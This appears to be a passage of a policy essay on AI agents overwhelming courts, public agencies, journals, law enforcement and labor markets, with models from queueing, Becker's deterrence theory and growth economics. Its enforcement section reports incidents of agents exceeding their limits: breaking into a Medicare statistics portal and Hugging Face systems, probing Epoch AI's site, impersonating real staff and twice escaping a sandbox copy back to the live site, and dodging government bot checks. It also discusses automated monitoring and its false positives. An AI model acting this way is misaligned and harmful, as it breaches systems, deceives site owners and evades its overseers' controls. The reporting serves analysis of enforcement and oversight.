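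The share of self-represented cases that end in a settlement rose slightly as the number of cases doubled. Shah and Levy count about 2,000 more of these cases resolved within 180 days in each quarter than before, and roughly 500 more settlements. About a quarter of the additional cases therefore ended in a settlement, compared with about a fifth of the earlier ones. If the new cases were mostly hopeless, the share should have fallen sharply, so these figures give little support to the view that AI has mainly produced junk. However, some defendants presumably settle weak cases because fighting them costs more, and the slower cases may turn out differently.

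Cohen-Sasson's results are less encouraging. Judges dismissed 61.1 percent of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, although the flagged ones cited more law. The flagged complaints came more often from people suing for the first time, so a few habitual litigants are unlikely to be behind them. But the share of self-represented plaintiffs excused from the filing fee fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent, so the newcomers don't seem to be mainly the very poor. Many people who can pay the $405 fee still can't afford a lawyer, so they may have an unmet need for legal help too.

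In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says that self-represented people still very rarely win, so it is unclear whether they are getting more justice or only more access to court. Cohen-Sasson answers that being heard has some value even to those who lose. If win rates stay the same while filings rise, more people also win in total.

A case takes up a court's time whichever side is right. Similarly, an office that suddenly receives 10,000 valid benefit claims needs about as many staff to process them as it would for 10,000 hopeless ones, and the valid claims cost more overall because the state also has to pay them. The right remedy depends heavily on whether the claims have merit. Deterring valid claims would be unjust, and a government that had budgeted on people not claiming would need to find the money. But if the office falls behind, people with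 strong claims wait in the same queue as everyone else.

### When good writing stops being a clue

*AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem congested bureaucracy, in which AI-generated submissions overwhelm public agencies' capacity to read and judge what the public sends them. The paper classes it among the risks that remain however well developers train their models, since a million polite and accurate letters break no rule.

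They also describe a less obvious problem, which remains even if an agency consulting the public on a new regulation checks everyone's identity so that nobody can pose as many people. Officials have traditionally treated a long, well-argued letter as a sign that the writer knows or cares a lot about the subject. Once everyone can use AI to write, such a letter may come from an expert or from somebody who typed one sentence into a chatbot. Officials can no longer tell at a glance which letters deserve close attention, so they must either read all of them closely or risk misjudging what the public wants. This argument doesn't rest on measurements, but it suggests that making writing easier could raise *L*, the time each submission needs, as well as *V*.

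Academic journals already have this problem. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) reports that submissions to the journal *Organization Science* rose by about 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT. According to figures Naito collected, researchers who started using language models produced between 24 and 89 percent more papers, depending on their field and background. In 2026, arXiv, a website where scientists post papers before journals review them, began limiting each person to two submissions a month.

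Editors depend on other researchers to review papers, usually without pay, so they can't easily buy more capacity. Some reviewers have turned to AI, and Naito cites an estimate that 21 percent of the reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were written entirely by AI. At two other conferences in 2025, about one in twenty papers that passed review contained at least two references that probably didn't exist.

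### Can AI process what AI submits?

A model that can write a letter for a few cents can also read one at that price, so an office could in principle use AI to keep up with the letters AI writes. Governments have started to do this. Brazil uses AI to detect fake medical certificates in claims for disability benefit, and British planning authorities use it to sort large numbers of public comments. But Schmitz and colleagues found that nearly all of these tools handle one step of the process and leave the rest to people.

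Bichler and Gopal study what happens in such a mixed system. Their model describes a journal, though they argue that it also applies to app stores and other bodies that certify things. The journal receives genuine papers at a rate *N*<sub>v</sub>, flawed papers at a rate *N*<sub>f</sub>, and marginal papers, which contain no errors but aren't worth publishing, at a rate *N*<sub>m</sub>. An AI check catches a fraction *δ* of the flawed papers. Human reviewers have to deal with the rest:

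$$M = N_v + (1-\delta)N_f + N_m$$

The waiting time follows the same formula as in the office, with *M* as the number of arrivals.

Suppose the reviewers can handle 100 papers a month, and the journal receives 60 genuine, 20 flawed and 10 marginal ones. Without an AI check, all 90 reach the reviewers and the average wait is a tenth of a month, or three days. A check that catches 80 percent of the flawed papers reduces the reviewers' load to 74 and the wait to about a day. Now suppose that papers become easier to write, so the flawed ones double to 40 and the marginal ones triple to 30. The check removes 32 papers a month, but 98 still reach the reviewers, and the wait is 15 days. Even a check that caught every flawed paper would only bring the wait back to three days, because the marginal papers contain no errors.

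Bichler and Gopal conclude that faster or better checking "need not shorten review". Review gets shorter only if checking saves more time than the additional submissions take up. In their model, those submissions come from papers becoming easier to write, while checking discourages some flawed ones because fewer get through. Long waits also drive away some genuine authors, which makes the remaining pool worse.

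A journal could add a second AI check to reject unimportant papers, but many public offices could not do the same, because the law requires them to answer valid information requests even when the subject is trivial. Much of what agents send to governments will probably be correct but matter little to anyone except the sender.

The alternative is to let AI make the decisions as well, which could let capacity grow as fast as the workload. In Naito's results, if the workload grows by 30 percent a year, doubling an office's capacity delays the point at which it falls behind by only 2.6 years, and a permanent 95 percent cut in the workload delays it by 11.4 years. Any tool that multiplies what each human reviewer can do also gives only a one-time gain. But if capacity grows by 30 percent a year too, the office never falls behind. Staff numbers can't grow that fast for long, but computing power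 can, and an office whose software made all the decisions could buy the same kind of computing power as the people sending the requests.

Naito doubts that this would work where mistakes are serious and no mechanical test can identify the correct answer. An AI reviewer also makes mistakes, so somebody has to check it, and an official who approves its decisions without reading them is vouching for something no person has reviewed. Bichler and Gopal describe an experiment that gives this view some support. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents produced 936 scientific studies and founded a journal. Referees who worked only from the text objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but also to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, so they could hardly tell the two apart.

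It could be reasonable to accept an imperfect AI if it errs less often than an overworked clerk. Naito replies that the total number of mistakes matters, and that this total rises if the volume grows faster than the error rate falls. If an AI halves the error rate and the number of decisions triples, there are 50 percent more mistakes. This objection is strong for patents or drug research, where one bad approval can hurt many people. It is weaker for benefits, because tripling the number of decisions also means many more people get what they are owed.

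The law and public opinion may restrict full automation before its error rate does. Current guidance prohibits American federal judges from using AI to draft opinions, and many countries limit automated decisions by government. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, argues that the real limit is public acceptance rather than computing power, because people will accept only so many delegated decisions before they stop regarding an institution's rulings as authoritative. Nobody has measured that point, and it probably differs between a parking permit and a custody dispute. Some countries already let software decide routine applications, where the rules are clear and the facts are in a database.

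Even there, people would still handle the difficult cases and the appeals. Suppose software settles 90 percent of an office's claims and passes the rest to staff. If the number of claims grows tenfold, the staff have as much work as before automation. At 30 percent growth a year, that takes almost nine years. The capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, and if claims grew at that rate, it would take a year and a half. Claims are unlikely to grow that fast while a person has to start each one, but an agent that receives an automated refusal could draft the appeal within minutes.

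## Can enforcement keep up with billions of new actors?

A backlog of complaints mainly hurts the people waiting, but when police and regulators fall behind, violations can also increase, because people who obeyed a rule out of fear notice that nobody is getting caught. Enforcement capacity is the number of violations that police, regulators and courts can detect and punish in a given time. If that capacity stays fixed while the number of actors grows, violations can grow much faster than the population, even if no actor becomes less honest.

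### When the threat of punishment works

Economists usually start from the work of Gary Becker. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, asked how much a government should spend on police and courts, and how heavily it should punish offenders. Spending matters because it helps determine the chance that an offender gets caught and convicted. In the simplest version of the theory, a threat deters a violation if

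$$pf > g$$

where *p* is the chance of punishment, *f* is the penalty and *g* is the gain from the violation. Someone who would gain $50 by shoplifting and risks a $400 fine will hold back if the chance of paying it is above one in eight.

Higher fines can make up for a shortage of police only up to a point. Under the formula, doubling the fine offsets halving the chance of punishment, and a legislature can raise fines without hiring anyone. But people can't pay more than they own, and judges hesitate to ruin someone over a small offense. Daniel Nagin's 2013 review of the research, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century*, also found much better evidence that likely punishment deters crime than that long sentences do.

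### Enforcement swamping

In 1993, the public policy scholar Mark Kleiman pointed out that *p* depends on how many other people are breaking the rule. If enforcers can handle *C* cases a year and there are *V* violations, each violator's chance of punishment is at most

$$p = \frac{C}{V}$$

Each additional violation lowers the risk of punishment for every other violator, which tempts more people to break the rules and lowers the risk again. Kleiman called this enforcement swamping.

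Suppose 1 percent of actors break a rule once a year whatever the risk, and everyone else breaks it only if the gain exceeds the expected penalty. Enforcers can handle 1,000 cases a year, and the penalty is ten times the gain.

| | 500,000 actors | 2 million actors |
|---|---|---|
| Actors who violate regardless | 5,000 | 20,000 |
| Chance of punishment | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Expected penalty | twice the gain | half the gain |
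| Everyone else | obeys | violates |

In the larger population, the threat of punishment doesn't deter any of the 1.98 million actors who would otherwise have obeyed. Once they break the rule too, there are 2 million violations, and each violator's chance of punishment falls to 1 in 2,000. This happens even though no actor has become worse and the penalty is unchanged.

The threat works only while there are fewer than 10,000 violations, so in this example the population can grow to just under a million without visible trouble. An official who watched it grow from 500,000 to 900,000 would see violations rise in proportion and might reasonably expect that to continue.

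Restoring compliance takes much more enforcement than maintaining it. Just over 2,000 cases a year would have kept 2 million actors compliant, but once all of them are violating the rules, stopping them takes more than 200,000 cases a year. Shrinking the population back to 500,000 wouldn't help, because with everyone violating, the chance of punishment would still be only 1 in 500.

Real people don't all gain the same amount from a violation, and most would not steal even if there were no police, so a real collapse would be more gradual and less complete. But even if only a tenth of the other actors would commit violations when they stand to gain, the number of violations jumps from 20,000 to 218,000. *Modeling the response of illicit drug markets to local enforcement* (1993) describes a similar threshold in a mathematical model of a street drug market, where police can control dealing only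 if their resources exceed a certain level. The market can also return fairly quickly after a crackdown.

A population of agents could quadruple in about a year if it grew as fast as the hardware capacity to run them.

### How much capacity there is

Police forces and courts are sized for human populations. The United States had about 240 sworn police officers per 100,000 residents in 2019, according to the FBI, and Eurostat puts the EU's recent figure at around 340. The Council of Europe's commission on the efficiency of justice counted an average of about 22 professional judges per 100,000 inhabitants in its member countries in 2020. American police cleared 17.2 percent of the property crimes known to them in 2019, usually by arresting someone. Even if all of those cases ended in punishment, the penalty would have to be about six times the gain to deter a thief who weighs the gain against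 the expected penalty, as Becker's model assumes.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration says that it and its state partners have about 1,850 inspectors for more than 8 million worksites. If each inspector visited a different site every working day, together they would need about 17 years to visit them all. The US Government Accountability Office found that the share of individual tax returns audited by the Internal Revenue Service fell from 0.9 percent for 2010 to 0.25 percent for 2019.

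Most Americans pay most of the tax they owe, although the simple theory predicts that nearly everyone would cheat at that audit rate. The penalty for civil tax fraud is 75 percent of the unpaid tax, on top of the tax itself, so a purely calculating taxpayer would be deterred only if the chance of an audit was above 57 percent. Some people pay because they are honest, but much of the compliance is due to employers reporting wages directly to the government, which means a wage earner who lies is likely to get caught without an audit.

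It would also be useful to know whether crime grows in proportion to population when nothing else changes. Luís Bettencourt and colleagues compared American cities in a 2007 paper and found that serious crime rises with population as

$$\text{crime} \propto N^{1.16}$$

A city ten times as large would then have about 45 percent more crime per resident. One suggested explanation is that people in larger cities have more contact with each other, which also raises wages and the number of patents.

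Later work has weakened the finding. Elsa Arcaute and colleagues (2015) showed that such exponents can change greatly depending on where researchers draw a city's boundary. Jorge Leitão and colleagues (2016) found that the evidence for a curve instead of a straight line often depends on statistical assumptions about how cities vary. In a comparison of 12 countries, Marcos Oliveira (2021) found that theft rose faster than population in most of them, while burglary rose in proportion to population. The exponent also comes from comparing cities of different sizes at one time, so it does not predict what happens as a city grows. American cities, for example, have grown since the early 1990s while crime has fallen steeply. The exponent is therefore weak evidence about a population of agents, which don't live in cities and can contact anyone.

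### What punishment means for a copy

Becker's condition assumes an actor that weighs a penalty against a gain. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reports that in some experiments language models choose as if they maximized expected utility, as economic theory assumes people do, but that other work disputes whether the models have stable preferences. It warns that nobody can be sure what an agent is optimizing. A fine can be collected only if the agent, or someone responsible for it, has money. Deleting a copy that has finished its task does it no harm that we know of, and every other copy with the same weights and dispositions keeps running.

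The penalty therefore has to fall on the user who assigned the task, the business that set up the agent, or the developer that trained the model. If that party wanted the violation, Becker's condition applies as before. But a company may also face a penalty for something it never wanted its agent to do, and the threat of that penalty may or may not make precautions worth buying. Suppose a safeguard costs $50,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a breach by one percentage point, and the penalty for a breach is $10 million. If every breach leads to a penalty, the safeguard saves $100,000 a year on average, so the company should buy it. If only one breach in five does, the safeguard saves $20,000, and a company that cares only about money won't buy it.

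### Finding out whose agent it was

To punish the owner of an agent, someone has to notice the violation, trace it and prove the case, so the chance of punishment is a product:

$$p = p_{\text{detect}} \times p_{\text{trace}} \times p_{\text{prove}}$$

If each of the three steps succeeds half the time, only one violation in eight leads to a penalty. With people, tracing usually begins with a witness, a face or a fingerprint. An agent leaves only digital records, and a company in another country may hold the ones that identify its owner.

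On June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What had happened | Days since the breach |
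|---|---|---|
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team had documented the incident | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| September 11 | Staff there saw the email in a daily check of the inbox | 84 |
| September 15 | They confirmed the weakness in the portal | 88 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials knew | 92 |

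OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records or personal information. The delay is still discouraging, because this was in some ways an easy case. OpenAI had complete records of its agent's actions and was willing to report the breach, yet found it only by looking back through billions of test and training runs. Services Australia learned of the breach from OpenAI's email. If a criminal had run the agent, nobody would have sent that email, and the agency might still not know.

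Epoch AI had a similar experience in October 2026 but got an explanation faster. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes three events in which agents probed Epoch AI's site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, without reaching any private data. The agents were part of a test by Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models. According to *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator* (Neely, 2026), Trajectory had given them an impossible task and told them never to give up, so they looked for answers that didn't exist. When Trajectory redirected them to a copy of the site, they found their way back to the real one, twice. The agents used the names and job titles of real employees, so a website owner can't rely on an agent's own account of whom it works for.

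Both organizations published reports voluntarily, and Trajectory's described a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave. Neely points out that no regulator required this, and argues that each side behaved well mainly because it knew the other would publish. That seems plausible for two research organizations with reputations to protect, but much less so for an anonymous fraudster.

When an agent's owner doesn't come forward, outsiders have to guess who it is. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) searched public web archives for traces of agents. They found that on June 17 agents had sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education website, including a crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The researchers told the department on September 25, 100 days later, and it said that it had seen no effect on its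 services. Some of the requests carried a label beginning with "oai", and most of those fitted a question in a public test of web search, which suggests an owner and a purpose. The researchers thought similar attempts on Canada's national archive resembled earlier OpenAI activity, but would not confidently attribute them to the company. Transluce, the AI research lab that published the study, lists both the model and its operator as unknown in an October entry in its *Incident Investigations*.

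A victim can detect an intrusion without knowing who was responsible. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an agent had broken into some of its systems. According to Elcomsoft, which makes forensic software, Hugging Face didn't know which model it was or who was running it, and found out five days later when OpenAI said the agent was its own.

Investigations are also expensive. METR (2026) estimates that its independent inquiry into that incident used about $400,000 of computing credits. *Frontier AI 'Incidents' go from a Trickle to a Flood* (Parekh, 2026) cites a September Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected agent behavior. Investigating 10,000 of them as thoroughly as METR did would take about $4 billion of computing credits. Most presumably need far less work, but somebody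 has to look at each one to find out.

### Can agents do the enforcing?

The obvious remedy is to use agents as investigators. Suppose that a share *k* of all *N* agents works on enforcement, that each of them handles *h* cases a year, and that a share *v* of the population violates. Then

$$p = \frac{khN}{vN} = \frac{kh}{v}$$

*N* cancels out, so growth no longer weakens the threat. In the swamping example, *p* has to exceed 0.1. If an agent can handle 100 cases a year, slightly more than one agent in 100,000 would have to work in enforcement, a far smaller share than police make up of the human population.

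AI has already greatly reduced the human work needed for detection. In Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts, a first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. At five minutes each, human reviewers would have needed about 380 working years. But Anthropic was searching its own records, which police would usually need legal authority to see.

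False accusations are a harder problem, because they also grow with the population. Suppose agents take a billion actions a day, of which 10,000 are violations. A monitor that catches 99 percent of violations and flags only one innocent action in a thousand would report 9,900 real violations and about a million innocent actions. Only about one report in a hundred would be correct. Either people have to check the reports, which brings back the shortage of people, or the system has to punish agents without checking. A second AI check could help a great deal, since innocent actions would rarely fail both, but only if its errors are independent of the first check's errors.

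Automated enforcement can repeat one mistake across a huge number of cases. From 2015, the Australian government used an automated calculation, known as Robodebt, to decide that people on benefits had been overpaid. It assumed that people earned their annual income evenly over the year, which is wrong for anyone with irregular work. A federal court later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least 1.7 billion Australian dollars from about 433,000 people. A careless clerk could have made the same mistake, but only for the few people whose cases that clerk handled.

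Automated enforcement works better for speeding than for fraud. The posted limit defines the offense, a license plate identifies the car's owner, and an owner who disagrees can go to court. Agents could probably enforce rules of this kind against other agents at almost any scale, provided that those agents have something like a license plate. Enforcing fraud laws is harder to automate because fraud depends on what somebody knew and intended. Searching an office or arresting a suspect also generally requires a human officer, and often a judge's approval.

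### The precedent of email spam

Spam is cheap to send, but automated defenses already block it on a scale that no government could have matched by hiring inspectors. In 2010, the security company Symantec estimated that 89 percent of email was spam. Kaspersky, another security company, put the share at about 47 percent in 2024, though the two companies monitored different traffic. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocks nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day, which is more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware. At that rate, at most about 15 million a day would get through, and since Gmail has well over a billion users, most people see very few.

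Filters limit spam without punishing anyone. In Becker's terms, they reduce the gain from sending it (*g*) and leave the chance of being caught (*p*) and the punishment (*f*) almost unchanged. Chris Kanich and colleagues measured the gain in a 2008 study, *Spamalytics*, by infiltrating a network of hijacked computers and tracking nearly 350 million advertisements for a fake pharmacy. The advertisements would have led to 28 sales. Spam can be profitable at that rate only because sending a message costs almost nothing. A sender who loses 99.9 percent of messages to a filter can make up for it by sending a thousand times as many, which may be why spam is still around half of all email after decades of filtering.

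Email also has some unusual advantages for enforcement. A provider may discard a message on suspicion, without a hearing, and the usual harm from a mistake is one lost message. It can also monitor billions of messages and quickly learn to recognize a new kind of spam. A tax office or a court has to give reasons and hear appeals, so it can't act on suspicion alone the way Gmail can.

Filters are also weakest against messages that look like ordinary business. In 2024, Americans filed only about 21,000 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center about criminals who posed by email as a boss or a supplier, but they reported losing $2.77 billion. A skilled person used to have to spend time on each victim, but an agent can now research the victim and write the messages.

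### A law-abiding majority

Karnofsky hoped that law-abiding AIs would keep the dangerous ones in check by outnumbering them. In the swamping example, 99 percent of the actors start out law-abiding, but this majority doesn't prevent swamping because its members obey only while the threat of punishment is credible. However, people could train agents to obey the law even when nobody is watching. If the 99 percent were trained this way, violations would rise from 5,000 to 20,000 as the population quadrupled and then level off, so swamping could not begin.

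This is a good reply, but it fails if agents will do whatever their users ask, as does the hope of training away malice. An owner who profits from breaking a rule needs only one capable model that will do it, so the owner must still face the threat of punishment.

Honest agents can't restrain dishonest ones through numbers alone. They must be able to recognize dishonest agents and then refuse to deal with them or report them. Hadfield and Koh describe a theoretical model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can make either goods for people or more machines, and some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than normal. If buyers can't perfectly tell mutants from ordinary machines, the mutants take over in every stable outcome, and all economic activity ends up as machines producing machines, with nothing left for human consumption. This extreme result doesn't apply directly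 to today's agents, because companies and users decide how many copies to run. But the model does show that an honest majority may not last if the dishonest minority grows faster and looks the same.

### A few companies instead of billions of agents

A regulator might not need to watch billions of agents, because most of the capable ones run on models from a small number of developers. Taxation suggests that supervising intermediaries can work very well. The US government supervises a few million employers, which report the wages of more than 100 million workers and withhold the tax. For 2014 to 2016, the US tax authority estimated that people misreported only about 1 percent of wage income, compared with 55 percent of income that hardly anyone but the earner reports, such as the takings of a small cash business.

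Spam had a similar weak point. Kirill Levchenko and colleagues reported in 2011, in *Click Trajectories*, that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95 percent of the drugs, fake luxury goods and software that spam advertised. It is far easier to go after a few banks than millions of hijacked computers that send spam.

Kleiman's own remedy for swamping, in his 2009 book *When Brute Force Fails*, was also to concentrate on small groups. Suppose all 2 million actors in the example are violating, and enforcers announce they will spend their 1,000 cases on one group of 5,000. The chance of punishment in that group rises to 0.2, so all but 50 of its members stop. Keeping the others deterred then takes only about six cases a year, so enforcers can move on to the next 5,000. They can't deter the whole population this way, because once they reach just under a million actors, keeping those actors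 deterred takes all 1,000 cases. That is still much better than spreading the cases over everyone.

A company that runs a million agents is a natural group of this kind. Tracing any one of its agents exposes the company. If 1,000 agents each break a rule once, and each independently has a 1 percent chance of being traced, the company is almost certain to be found out. Regulators could also require developers to report failures. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points to aviation, healthcare and industrial safety, where formal systems collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents so that investigators can find causes before more people get hurt. If reporting had been mandatory, Australia would not have had to rely on OpenAI's willingness to email a public inbox, although a reporting deadline doesn't help until the company notices the failure.

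However, responsibility is often split between companies. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) examine how the EU's AI Act divides duties among the developer of a model, the company that builds an agent on it and the business that uses the agent. They argue that agents worsen the gaps in what each party knows about the others. For example, a developer may see that a model sent a payment instruction without knowing that the business using it had no right to the money. Enforcement is also divided, between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, and Gardhouse et al. doubt that governments have the money and expertise it requires.

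The number of companies is also growing. Transluce's October entries include agents running on models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu, and on xAI's Grok, that tried to get around registration and bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency, apparently without success. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) notes that developers had released hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents by early 2026. Matias and Zhang are most concerned about models that anyone can download. In June, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. When a model runs on a private computer, its developer also receives no transcripts to search.

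Regulators could control most agents by supervising a few large companies and still miss the agents most likely to break the law, because people who plan to break it have a reason to use unsupervised models. If supervised companies ran 95 percent of two billion agents, the other 100 million would still be outside the regulators' control.

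## Can labor markets absorb a workforce that can be copied?

Courts and regulators have fixed staffs, so extra work piles up, but a labor market can adjust to extra workers. If more people want jobs, wages can fall until employers hire them, and cheap labor gives investors a reason to build factories and offices that employ them. Economists call a sudden rise in the number of workers a labor supply shock, and several places have had large ones with little lasting damage to pay. A human-level agent is also an extra worker, so perhaps the market could absorb agents in the same way.

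### What extra workers do to wages

Economists often describe an economy's output with the equation

$$Y = K^{1/3} L^{2/3}$$

where *Y* is output, *K* is capital (machines, buildings, vehicles) and *L* is the number of workers. Competing employers pay a worker what one more worker adds to output, which is

$$w = \frac{2}{3}\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{1/3}$$

The wage therefore depends only on capital per worker. If the number of workers rises fivefold and capital stays the same, output nearly triples but the wage falls by about 42 percent, because each worker has only a fifth as much equipment. The return on capital also nearly triples, which gives investors a strong reason to add more. When capital has doubled, the wage is 26 percent below its starting level, and when capital has also risen fivefold, the wage is back to that level.

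How much workers lose depends on the size of the shock and on how long capital takes to catch up. Even at 10 percent a year, which is very fast, capital takes 17 years to grow fivefold. The hardware capacity to run agents has grown nearly fivefold in a single year.

### Miami, Israel and the doubling of the world's workforce

On April 20, 1980, Fidel Castro declared that Cubans who wanted to move to the United States could leave from the port of Mariel. About 125,000 people crossed to Florida in private boats over the next few months, and about half of them settled in Miami, where the labor force grew by 7 percent. *The Impact of the Mariel Boatlift on the Miami Labor Market* (Card, 1990) found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of the less-skilled workers who already lived there. Unemployment in Miami did rise from 5.0 to 7.1 percent between April and July, but unemployment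 followed a similar pattern in the rest of Florida and the country (Card, 1989 working paper).

An average can hide a loss to a small group. About 60 percent of the newcomers had not finished high school, so the number of high school dropouts in Miami's workforce rose by 18.4 percent. In *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, Borjas looked only at men in this group and found that their wages fell by 10 to 30 percent. This result is weakened by a small sample, since the survey reached only about 20 such men in Miami each year.

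Peri and Yasenov (2015), in *The Labor Market Effects of a Refugee Wave*, used different comparison cities, found no significant fall in wages, and attributed the large fall to measurement error in tiny samples. Borjas objected that their sample included teenagers who were still in school. Michael Clemens and Jennifer Hunt then found that the share of black men among the low-skilled workers surveyed in Miami had gone up, which would lower the average wage even if nobody's pay changed. Borjas (2019), in a reply also titled *The Wage Impact of the Marielitos*, answered that the timing of this change doesn't match the fall in wages. But even Borjas (2017), in *Still More On Mariel*, found that low-skill wages in Miami had fully recovered by 1990, so the dispute is about how much one group's wages fell over a few years.

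Soviet migration to Israel was a larger shock and affected a whole country. From the end of 1989 to 1997, over 710,000 people arrived and the working-age population grew by 15 percent, about half of it in the first two years. Cohen and Hsieh (2000), in *Macroeconomic and Labor Market Impact of Russian Immigration in Israel*, found that the average wages of native Israelis fell by 20 percent in 1990 and 1991 and were back to their old level by 1997. The return on capital rose at first, firms invested heavily, mostly with foreign money, and capital per worker recovered. This sequence fits the theory better than the size of the wage drop does. Under the simple formula, the roughly 8 percent growth in workers in the first two years should have lowered wages by only about 2.5 percent. Friedberg's 1997 working paper notes that Israel also went through a Palestinian uprising and the Gulf War in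 those years. Real wages had also started to fall in 1989, when the migration had barely begun.

Friedberg (2001), in *The Impact of Mass Migration on the Israeli Labor Market*, compared occupations instead of years. Native wages grew much more slowly in occupations that took in more immigrants. But the immigrants may have ended up in occupations where wages were already lagging, so Friedberg used their old occupations in the Soviet Union to predict where they would go. A Soviet engineer's choice of career can't have depended on Israeli pay years later. With this correction, the estimated harm to native wages disappeared.

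The correction depends on how well the immigrants' old occupations predict their new ones, and Cohen and Hsieh found almost no link between the two. Israel had 30,000 engineers in 1989, and another 57,000 arrived between 1990 and 1993. Yet more than half of the immigrants who had jobs in 1990 worked in manufacturing, in construction or as unskilled laborers. Many lacked the Hebrew they needed for their professions, so the number of working engineers did not immediately triple. Eckstein and Weiss (2001), in *The Integration of Immigrants from the Former Soviet Union*, adjusted the count of workers for this slow start and found that capital per unit of labor stayed almost constant. *The dynamic impact of immigration on natives' labor market outcomes* (2011) finds that a 10 percent rise in the immigrant share lowers native wages by 1 to 3 percent, and that the effect fades after four to seven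 years.

The nearest precedent in size is the entry of China, India and the former Soviet bloc into the global economy, mostly in the 1990s, which the Harvard economist Richard Freeman called "the great doubling". In *The new global labor market*, Freeman (2008) estimated that it raised the workforce of the global economy from 1.46 billion to 2.93 billion. These countries brought little useful capital, so capital per worker fell to 61 percent of what it would otherwise have been. Freeman expected the ratio to take about three decades to recover.

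Freeman illustrated the danger with a "mad economist" who clones the entire American workforce. Wages fall and unemployment rises unless the country's capital also doubles. Nobody has cleanly measured how much the real doubling of the global workforce lowered wages elsewhere, because it affected every country at once, leaving none for comparison. But the gains and losses were uneven. In China, urban workers' real earnings more than doubled between 1990 and 2002. In Central America, where wages were three to four times China's, union leaders reported that clothing firms were demanding longer hours for the same pay and threatening to move.

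| Shock | Rise in the number of workers | Time it took | Wage fall in the formula before capital catches up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mariel boatlift, Miami | 7% | About five months | 2% |
| Soviet migration, Israel | 8% | Two years | 2.5% |
| Great doubling, world | 100% | About a decade | 15%, allowing for the newcomers' own capital |
| Hypothetical fivefold rise | 400% | | 42% |

A 2 percent fall would be nearly impossible to detect in a survey of one city, so Card's finding is roughly what the standard theory predicts. It is weak evidence that a much larger shock would also be harmless.

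### Why copies are harder to absorb than migrants

The Mariel boatlift ended after a few months, but firms will keep starting more AI copies for as long as another one earns more than it costs to run. If wages began to recover, as they did in Israel, starting more copies would become profitable again.

Investment may not help as much either. Israeli firms bought equipment for people to use, which made them more productive. Much of today's investment buys chips to run more agents, so it adds workers as well as tools. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, spending on data centers, AI hardware and networks came to 1.4 percent of American output in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent before the boom. But the products that agents design still need factories, and the number of factories is not growing as fast as the number of agents.

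Workers in Miami could also move to other cities, and Israel could borrow abroad to pay for its investment boom. But agents can start work in every country on the same day, and the world as a whole cannot borrow from anyone else.

Migrants spend most of what they earn where they live, on rent, food and haircuts, which creates work for others. An agent's earnings go to its owner and to the suppliers of its chips and electricity. Total spending need not fall, because the owner can spend the money, but a billion dollars spent on chips employs different people, and probably fewer, than the same amount spent in shops and restaurants.

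Agents skip the slow start that shielded Israel's engineers, because a copy of a model that can program in Hebrew can do so on its first day. Hadfield and Koh add that developers can build agents with no dislike of work, and that an improvement to one agent can spread to all the others in a firm. A firm can run a copy for any job that covers its running costs, even if the wage is below what most people would accept.

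Unlike migrants, human-level agents as defined here can do only what a person at a computer can do, so they don't compete with people for physical work. Nurses and electricians may earn more if agents make their paperwork cheaper and this raises demand for the rest of their work.

### Computers that help workers, then replace them

In Hanson's 2001 growth model, whether machines raise or lower wages depends on how many jobs they can do. Each job makes the others more valuable, so when computers do a few jobs well, the people who do the rest earn more. As computers get cheaper, they take over more jobs. Once they can replace people in general, investors keep adding machine workers until the wage matches the cost of running one. From then on, the wage falls with the price of computers, which halves every two years in Hanson's example.

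Suppose making a product takes equal amounts of 100 tasks, and doing more of one task can't make up for doing less of another. There are 100 people, each able to do every task, and enough computing power to do the work of another 300 on the tasks that software has mastered. If software can do 60 of the tasks, it has more than enough computing power for them, and output depends on how fast people can do the other 40, so employers compete for people and pay them well.

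If software then improves until it can do 90 tasks, only 40 people are needed for the other ten. The remaining 60 do the same tasks as the computers and earn what a computer earns. No employer will pay the 40 more than that, because any of the 60 would do their jobs for that pay.

| Tasks software can do | Computing power, in workers | Output | Pay per person (first row = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
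| 60 | 300 | 2.5 | 100 |
| 90 | 300 | 4 | 40 |
| 90 | 2,000 | 10 | 400 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 21 | 40 |

Between the first two rows, output rises by 60 percent and pay falls by 60 percent, even though ten tasks still require a person. In the third row, computing power grows to the equivalent of 2,000 workers while those ten tasks still require people, so people become scarce again and earn four times as much as at the start. Adding copies therefore raises wages as long as there is essential work only people can do. In the last row there is no such work, and people earn as little as in the second row, in an economy that produces five times as much.

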